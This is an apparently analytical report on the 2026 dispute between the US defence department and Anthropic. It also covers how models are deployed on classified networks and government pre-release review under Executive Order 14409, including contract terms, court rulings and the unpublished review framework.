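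On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the act covers the risk that "any person" may introduce unwanted functions or otherwise manipulate a system. The majority concluded that the act requires no hostile intent, and that it was enough that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations. It treated the department's failure to give the required notice as a harmless error, and found that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and was unconnected to its advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, taking the view that the act does require malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

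| | § 3252 designation | FASCSA designation |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | District court, northern California | Appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, 2–1 (25 September 2026) |
| Why the court thought the department acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Status in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, rehearing requested |

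The different statutes explain much of the split, but the courts also read the same events differently. According to Steptoe, the Washington majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would breach its terms. In Lin's account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The reported objection to an operation came from a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

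The Washington judges thought it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. The California record shows that updating Claude means replacing it with a new model, which cloud providers and the department test before use. The majority asked whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable and resolved doubts in the government's favour, a standard that thin evidence can meet. Lin's account of what happened is more detailed and better supported than the majority's.

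On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*), though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. There were no public reports of a decision by early December.

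In the meantime, the FASCSA designation is binding. Mondaq notes that contractors need not remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, but the department had already asked some to certify that they were not using it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the ruling could let agencies use the act against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

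### Who should decide what is allowed

The government argues that limits on military force should come from people whom voters can remove. Congress passes the laws and the president commands the forces, but a company's executives answer to neither for how a war goes. A private usage policy could also make a commander wait for a company's permission in the middle of an operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy, but someone would still have to grant exceptions to it.

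Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. It claimed only the right of any seller to decline terms, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The Clearinghouse's record of the Washington case lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior military officers and 149 former judges.

These positions conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. The democratic argument is a good reason for the department to insist on its term and to buy elsewhere if a supplier refuses, and both Lin and Anthropic accepted that the department could do so. It is a much weaker reason to order unrelated agencies to drop the product or to forbid contractors to use it in civilian work. The case is harder when a supplier several tiers down the supply chain imposes restrictions that the department never agreed to and that could affect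 a weapons system. The department then has a legitimate interest in knowing about the restrictions and excluding the product, and the Washington court upheld roughly that power.

Amodei's point about surveillance also shows a gap in the government's argument. A practice may be lawful only because Congress has not yet considered it, and a contract that permits every lawful use then leaves the decision to the executive branch. A developer's refusal is a poor substitute for legislation, but it can at least make the question public.

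### What OpenAI agreed to

On 27 February, the day of the ban, OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, claims stronger protections than Anthropic had and lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract language it quotes is more permissive than the list. It allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Anthropic had wanted its limit to hold regardless of the department's policy.

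The original surveillance term was also narrow. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could still allow monitoring under some constraint. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The new text covers personal data bought from commercial sources, which the first version had not mentioned. OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use its services. The amendment comes much closer to what Anthropic had asked for, although "intentionally" leaves unclear whether the ban applies when surveillance is a by-product of another task.

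OpenAI relies more on technical control than on contract wording. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software, can update the classifiers that detect prohibited uses, and keeps its own cleared staff involved. Anthropic had none of this on the department's systems. If OpenAI's description of these safeguards is accurate, it would have more practical ability to detect and stop a prohibited use than Anthropic ever had. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later obtained. Outsiders cannot check how the safeguards perform on a classified network.

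The department therefore obtained its "lawful purposes" wording from OpenAI while accepting limits close to those it had punished Anthropic for demanding. OpenAI's willingness to sign also made the department's threat to Anthropic more credible, because the department could more easily do without Anthropic once it had another supplier. OpenAI said that it opposed the designation and had asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer.

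### Presidential Memorandum 11

Three months later President Trump extended the department's position to the whole national security establishment. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, requires agencies to ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

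The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct at odds with its policies. Agencies may do so for default, meaning the contractor has failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The instruction also covers contracts under which such a company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires the relationship, and must report each waiver within 30 days to two of the president's senior advisers.

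The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a duty to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use, and notes that many see it as a response to the Anthropic case. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets it similarly. The policy's text is less definite. It never mentions usage policies, and it forbids the power to block or alter a working system. On a literal reading, Anthropic's written restrictions are less of a problem than OpenAI's safety software, which OpenAI runs and updates at its own discretion. An agency could argue that a contractual right to withdraw the service also counts as a power to prevent use, but OpenAI claims that right too. Much will depend on how agencies write the policy into contracts.

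The memorandum also bears on OpenAI's weapons term, because it orders the department to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days. OpenAI maintains that its contract fixes the standards that applied at signing. The quoted text on testing does give the directive's date, January 2023. But the sentence on human control refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date, so the department could argue that relaxing its policy would also relax the contract.

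### Permission to use and permission to release

The government's leverage over permitted uses is well documented. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions under pressure, OpenAI accepted the department's general formula, and Hegseth made the same demand of every AI supplier in his January order. The leverage has limits, since Anthropic kept two prohibitions and bore the consequences, and OpenAI won an amendment within days of signing. Still, a developer that wants defence work now knows which restrictions may lose it the contract.

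Leverage over public release is a separate question, and the dispute offers little evidence of it. The department wanted fewer restrictions on its own use of Claude, and nothing in the court's statement of facts suggests that it objected to the public's use of the model. Memorandum 11 also concerns the government's own access. It tells agencies to buy the newest models quickly from several vendors, with the aim of "closing the capability gap" between what is available to the public and to national security staff, and so seems to assume that the public has access to more capable models.

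The timing of Anthropic's first restricted Mythos release also weakens the case that defence contracts drove it. Anthropic announced the release on 7 April, after the department had designated the company a supply-chain risk and begun removing its products. Anthropic may have hoped that Mythos would repair the relationship. It briefed senior officials before the release and put resources into securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers, and on 17 April Amodei and White House officials discussed working together. That hope would explain why Anthropic offered the government access, but not why it withheld the model from everyone else.

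Purchasing could still affect release through Tillipman's scoring advantage. If agencies began to favour bidders that submit their models for government review, developers would have a commercial reason to give officials access before other customers. Under the executive order, that access lasts up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners, so the direct effect would be a delay of weeks. Holding a model back for longer would require a tender or contract that makes later release, or no release, a condition of sale.

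## How models are installed on classified networks and adapted for them

ChatGPT and Claude normally run in data centres that anyone can reach over the internet, but classified networks are cut off from the internet. After a contract is signed, someone has to install a copy of the model inside the network, get it approved and connect it to secret documents before intelligence analysts can use it, then replace it when a better version comes out. The developer loses much of its ability to monitor and control the model, and the copy can become a different model from the one the public uses.

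### From the public cloud to an isolated one

To install a model on a classified network, a developer first needs approved servers, either its own or a partner's. The Department of Defense sorts cloud services into Impact Levels by how sensitive their data may be. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified material, and Level 6 is for secret data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Anthropic used Palantir, whose platform offered Claude at up to the secret level from late 2024. Scientific American reports that, by public accounts, this made Claude the first large language model used inside classified systems. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* pointed out that OpenAI's models were not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses, when the company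 signed its agreement for classified work in February 2026.

At this stage the developer still has full control of its model but cannot set the timetable. Even approval for unclassified work can be slow. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT would soon join GenAI.mil, the department's platform for everyday AI use. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that by June OpenAI expected a debut in "early July". Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing.

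Next, the weights have to be copied onto the approved machines. A cloud provider can host the weights of a closed model such as Claude in an isolated part of its cloud, so that the agency can send questions to the model without holding the weights itself. If the model is open-weight, the agency or a contractor can download the weights and transfer them to the approved machines, possibly without the developer ever knowing.

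An installed model usually reads secret documents without being trained on them. Other software finds the relevant files and supplies them with the user's question. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the department's main system for organising intelligence, is a rough example. Analysts use Maven to gather satellite images and drone footage, which went to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

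Connecting a model to many sources can create new secrets. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A model has access to maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment data and deployment plans, each properly protected. When a user asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the model produces an assessment of military weakness that none of the documents contained. An agency therefore has to protect the model's answers as well as its sources, which is another reason to keep the developer from seeing those answers.

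Updates are also slower on an isolated network, since each new version of Claude needs testing before it replaces the old one. In an April 2026 filing to the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic said that it could not manipulate the installed copy (Associated Press, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, 2026) and denied having any "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). The arrangement protects the department from sudden changes during an operation, but the department keeps using the older version, with any faults the developer has since corrected, until the new one passes its tests.

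### What the developer can still see

Anthropic also stated in its filing that it had no visibility into how the department used the installed model. A few weeks earlier, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*) had written, based partly on private sources, that Claude Gov came with classifiers that could block a request or flag it for later analysis, and that Anthropic engineers working alongside the users could monitor queries. Both accounts could be true if cleared engineers saw some queries on site but could not report what they learned to the company. If they routinely monitored use, however, "no visibility" was an overstatement. The filing is stronger evidence, because the government had a strong incentive to contest it and later dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model.

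OpenAI describes a closer connection to its models, and an open-weight developer may have none at all.

| | Claude on classified networks | OpenAI's models, February 2026 agreement | An open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Approved clouds and contractors' platforms | Cloud only, never on devices in the field | Any approved machine, including in the field |
| What the developer sees | Nothing, by its court filing; some queries, by Mowshowitz's account | Enough to check for prohibited uses, by OpenAI's account | Nothing |
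| What the developer can change | Nothing in the installed copy, though it can offer a new version | The safety software around the model | Nothing |

Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* lists a ban on field devices among the agreement's safeguards. The ban matters because a drone or missile may have to work without a link to a data centre. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The terms on supervision are secret because the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of a contract amendment dated 27 February. Another clause lets OpenAI station engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run operations.

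The records for Google and xAI contain no oversight section. That is only weak evidence of looser supervision, because The Intercept had not yet received those companies' classified-network agreements.

Even a developer with staff on site may not know what its model contributed to a particular decision. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

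### Eight companies and GenAI.mil

Until 2026 the department depended on Claude for this kind of classified work. On 1 May it announced agreements to put other companies' products on Level 6 and Level 7 networks for "lawful operational use". It first named seven companies, then added Oracle a few hours later. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which supplies the Grok models xAI developed) offer their own closed models, while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly provide cloud services.

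Nvidia and Reflection AI bring open-weight models into the same programme. Defense One (2026) quotes an advocate of start-ups that adapt open models for secret use, who argued that a model "85% as capable" as GPT-5 is more useful if it runs on a poor battlefield connection while GPT-5 is "in a data center you can't reach". He pointed out that Iran had targeted an Amazon facility in Bahrain. The 85% figure is rhetorical and untested, but his point about location is sound, and OpenAI's cloud-only rule leaves that part of the market to other companies.

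The May announcement named the companies the department had chosen, but it did not show which models its staff were using on secret networks that month. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still settling details. The department gave no prices or availability dates for the models, and DefenseScoop could not establish which companies already had full authorisation.

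Much more is public about GenAI.mil, which handles sensitive but unclassified work at Level 5. The department opened it in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with only Google's Gemini at first. By the department's count, over 1.3 million people had used it within five months, and the total was almost 1.7 million by July, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. ChatGPT and Grok became available on 31 August, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

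Those totals count everyone who has ever tried the platform. Users wrote "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months. If that means between 20 and 99 million, the average user sent 3 to 15 prompts a month, which is light use for a tool meant to change how the department works. Some units get far more from it than others. Captain Ryan Hetrick leads a task force that builds AI tools with military users. He told a conference in November that an agent (a program in which a model carries out a task in several steps) had cut one cyber job at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15.

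For some government staff, the public product is still better than the one they have at work. One official told Vincent (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026) that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could do the work of four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil offered no programming interface and no access to email. This is one person's estimate about an unclassified platform.

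### "Minimal refusal rates"

The first difference between a government version of a model and the public one is usually what it refuses to do. OpenAI's public chatbot refuses to help plan a specific attack or choose targets for a strike, which is ordinary work for some military staff. Developers can change these refusals by training the model further or by loosening the filters around it. Anthropic has made Claude Gov less likely to refuse to work with classified material.

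The Department of Defense also wanted OpenAI models that would rarely refuse requests in national security work. A version of the company's contract in The Intercept's records, numbered P00003, calls for "minimal refusal rates" in such work. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied ever agreeing to this. An OpenAI spokesperson said the department had proposed the wording in an early draft and removed it after the company objected.

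The documents do not fit that explanation well. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. In a separate document, signed on 6 February, OpenAI and the government appear to accept an expanded P00003. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the disputed clause was the signed one, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. According to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, the department later said that the phrase appears in no active contract. That statement does not rule out an earlier contract that has since been replaced, although OpenAI's own denial covers replaced contracts too.

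According to both OpenAI and the records, the department asked for the clause, but neither source establishes whether OpenAI signed it. The later agreement still refers to "mission-focused" models, but the government redacted so much of the text that outsiders cannot tell how these differ from ChatGPT.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. But OpenAI says that it is not supplying "guardrails off" models, and the phrase could also describe a model that has gone through safety training and still accepts nearly every military request. Preventing prohibited uses would then depend almost entirely on separate software that monitors for them.

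### What the developers and the department teach each other

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which changes its weights. It can change what the model refuses to do, and it can also make the model better at tasks such as reading radar reports or drafting orders in the correct format. The 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas that include intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The department later added items to the list of what it was buying, and the government redacted their descriptions.

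The four contracts also set up an exchange of information between the department and the developers. The department may give developers test data for military tasks and briefings on its missions and on threats. In return, the developers brief the department on how their models perform, forecast the risks of their next models and take part in tabletop exercises, which rehearse a crisis on paper. Officials can therefore learn about a developer's future models before the public does, even without a formal pre-release review. Khlaaf objected that a company has a conflict of interest when it forecasts the risks of its own products, and she would prefer independent assessment.

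Under the contracts, the military briefings are meant "to inform development / release of technologies". This wording gives the department no veto, and "release" may refer only to products for military users. But at these regular, private briefings, an official could tell a developer that some capability would be dangerous in public hands.

### Training on secret material

Training a model on secret reports, rather than including them in a prompt, could make the model's weights classified. The developer could then no longer copy the weights back to its commercial servers.

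MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the department was discussing letting AI companies train models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, which cited a US defence official, the department planned to set up secure environments where the companies could train military versions of their models. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need a security clearance to see any of it. It intended to test such training on unclassified data first. The Decoder notes that this would be the first time models had material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments built into them.

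By early December 2026 neither the department nor any developer had publicly confirmed that training on classified data had begun, although Salesforce had just launched a product for training models inside classified systems. Contracts for such work could be among the redacted items, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that training had not begun.

Training of this kind may be of limited use because frontier developers replace their models every few months. Each time, the department would have to repeat its secret training on the new model and test the result, or keep using a specialised version of an old one. Supplying documents along with each question avoids this problem, because the same documents work with any model.

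### Taking Claude out

The break with Anthropic was an unplanned test of how easily the department can replace a model. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth gave his staff six months to stop using Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and analysts were using a system that included Claude to sort intelligence for the war.

The department was still using Claude when the deadline passed in late August. On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". It gave the same statement to a trade outlet, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. By its own account, the department took a little over seven months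 to stop using Claude and finished more than five weeks late.

Several people familiar with the work told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim about Maven. He may have meant that the new models were in place while some users kept using the old one, or the BBC's sources may have been describing an earlier period. The sources also said that staff used Anthropic's tools, including its Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

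Lauren Kahn, the Georgetown analyst, told the BBC the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play". A replacement needs its own security approval, and people have to rewrite and retest instructions they had tuned to one model's behaviour. A former senior defence official said some officials had also worried about moving to OpenAI and other tools. Michael claimed that Maven users who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He had led the department's side of the dispute and has an obvious interest in calling the change a success.

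The episode suggests that a developer whose model is inside a classified system has real but temporary leverage. The department could not drop Claude immediately, even though the defence secretary publicly demanded it, but it dropped it within the year, during wartime. The department's response is to keep several models available at once, which should make the next replacement quicker and also weakens any one supplier's case for special treatment.

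### A second line of models

The publicly known adapted models are based on commercial ones. The department advertised ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience", and Google's model is a government edition of Gemini. Anthropic sold Claude to the public well before it announced Claude Gov. Starting with a commercial model makes economic sense, because training the original model is the expensive part and ordinary customers pay for most of it. Installing a copy on a secret network takes nothing from those customers except the chips needed to run it.

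The first effect of installing models on classified networks is therefore a second line of models that the public cannot see, while the originals stay on sale. The two lines can become different, so an outside researcher who measures how often ChatGPT refuses to help with an attack learns little about ChatGPT Mil, and nothing certain about a "mission-focused" model on a Level 7 network. The public may also be unable to tell which version of the original a secret model came from.

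That would change if the strongest original models reached the secret networks first and stayed there. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos in the spring of 2026, when the model was not on general sale, so early government access is plausible, but it does not by itself keep a model from the public. The department could also train its own model from scratch. Its planned data centres would supply the computers, but most people who know how to train a frontier model work for AI companies.

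Training on classified data could have the same result if it gave a model abilities that public data could not. Intelligence reports seem unlikely to improve a model's general reasoning, since they mostly contain facts. Cyber operations are a more plausible case, because an agency's records of unpublished software flaws and past intrusions could teach a model skills that its public version lacks. The weights would then be classified, so the developer could not sell the improved version to anyone else.

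## Government review of models before release

In a pre-release review, government testers work on a model before ordinary customers can buy it, so officials learn what it can do while the developer is still deciding how to release it. Most models on classified networks, by contrast, are ones that developers already sell. In the United States, pre-release reviews began with testing agreements between developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. A June 2026 executive order then gave the NSA a leading role.

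### CAISI's testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign testing agreements, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. The Next Web reported that, until then, none of those three companies' models had been subject to government review before release.

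The agreements cover testing both before and after release. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The total does not separate tests done before release from those done after, so it does not show how often the government tests a model before release.

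Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. This lets testers measure what a model can do, and so what a criminal could do with it after bypassing the safeguards. A tester who asks an ordinary chatbot to break into a network mostly learns how well it refuses. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Officials may therefore see a more capable version of a model than the one that goes on sale.

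The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI also has no power to compel anyone, so a company that found dangerous capabilities in its own model could legally decline the test and release the model anyway. The centre has since lost its director and stopped publishing its research, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

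### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its rules on reviewing models are in Section 3, which has three clauses (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

Clause (a) gave agencies 60 days to develop the classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would fall below the threshold. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to see its own result.

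Clause (b) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The developer and the government also choose those partners together, and the partners get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

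Under the order, trusted partners get the model after the government does, and the public gets it later still, though press reports often describe the review period as 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does. It also has no procedure for approving a model, refusing it or extending the review, so officials have no decision to make when the 30 days end.

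Clause (c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, such as export control. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that believed officials were running a disguised licensing scheme would have to sue under another law, as Anthropic did over its supply-chain risk designation.

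Early access is meant to support the defensive work in Section 2. That section directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027.

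### From 90 days to 30

Trump nearly signed a version with a much longer review on 21 May. According to Lawfare, the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. The draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full, allowed the government up to 90 days with a model and contained the same disclaimer about licensing.

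David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary framework might later become mandatory. *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also lobbied against the draft. Trump told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way" of the country's lead.

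The order Trump signed twelve days later "virtually mirrors" the draft except for the cut to 30 days, according to LaCasse in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Politico called the change the AI industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The companies won a shorter review, but the order kept the classified benchmark, the NSA's role and the joint choice of partners, the parts that could support a mandatory system later, as Sacks had warned.

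### The unpublished framework

Agencies completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two days later the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. On 4 August officials took a group of companies through it. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google was also there and that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

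Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration planned to share the framework's details only with participating companies. Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so officials could have published the framework but chose not to.

Outsiders know of the contents only through unnamed people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* has the fullest account, and Nolan's own source confirmed that the main terms lacked clear definitions. The table compares those reports with the order.

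| | Text of Executive Order 14409 | Framework, as unnamed sources described it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Excluded, with no restriction on them after release |
| Who is in charge | NSA director determines coverage, after consulting others | Various officials carry out the review; no single agency does |
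| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review of a model as close to public release as possible |
| Protection of the model | Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and nondisclosure | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government select them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

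If these accounts are right, the framework is wider than the order in one respect, because "national security risks" could include biology or weapons design as well as hacking. Because neither main term is defined, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered.

It is unclear whose employees the limit on access covers. Nolan took it to mean that a company's staff could make only limited use of their model during the review. That would significantly hinder developers, who use unreleased models in their research, but it would also address risks from such internal use. However, the order requires protection against insider risk when the government has access to a model, so the limit may apply to federal employees instead. The published text fits this second reading better, though only the framework itself could settle the question.

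Because the review excludes open-weight models, it does not cover the Chinese releases that, by Nolan's account, worry Washington most. Their developers would have had little reason to take part anyway. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that". American companies that publish weights, by contrast, could submit a model before publishing it, but Nolan found that they did not know whether they were allowed to. Some feared that customers would come to prefer closed models with an apparent government seal of approval.

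In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains. Accounts differ on who was consulted. Stan, citing Semafor, reported that officials had generally left out smaller and open-source companies, whereas Forlini's sources had seen "a variety of smaller companies" at the August meeting. Both accounts could be true if officials invited a few small companies but left out most.

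The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). As of early December, there were no public reports that it had been published or changed.

By then the administration was giving more public attention to a separate one-page pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Six companies promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed dates for the first steps, including the hiring of external auditors by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The Accord covers how companies check themselves, so it does not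 resolve the open questions about government review.

### Thirty days and a seven-week lead

A month is a long time in the AI market because leading models are soon overtaken. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into an index of model capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median leader on that index held first place for 49 days.

Suppose a developer finishes a model that would lead for 49 days and uses the full 30 days of government access before offering it to anyone else. If its rivals do not wait, it loses about 60% of its lead and has 19 days left in first place. A period of access for trusted partners follows. If that lasts 13 days, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, six days remain. Under the 90-day period in the May draft, the typical leader would have lost first place well before its partners received the model.

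How much a developer loses by waiting depends heavily on what its rivals do. If every developer waits 30 days, the gaps between their releases stay the same, and customers get each model a month later. A developer stands to lose much more by waiting alone, which may help explain why the large companies accepted the framework as a group. Open-weight developers, if the framework does exclude them, gain up to a month to catch up.

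The review may delay a release by less than 30 days, since a developer can let officials test a model while it finishes its own safety work and prepares the launch. Submitting an early version adds little delay, but officials then test something different from what customers will get. Officials reportedly asked for versions close to launch, which makes the results more relevant but is more likely to delay sales.

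### The case that this is licensing

A licensing law normally requires a company to get permission before it acts, allows an authority to refuse, and penalises anyone who goes ahead without it. Section 3 of the order does none of these things, but the critics claim that developers now behave as if it did.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the most detailed version of this argument. Its author, Adam Conner, also wrote the October article on the framework's open questions. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export control directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the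 model generally only after the administration gave what Axios called "the green light".

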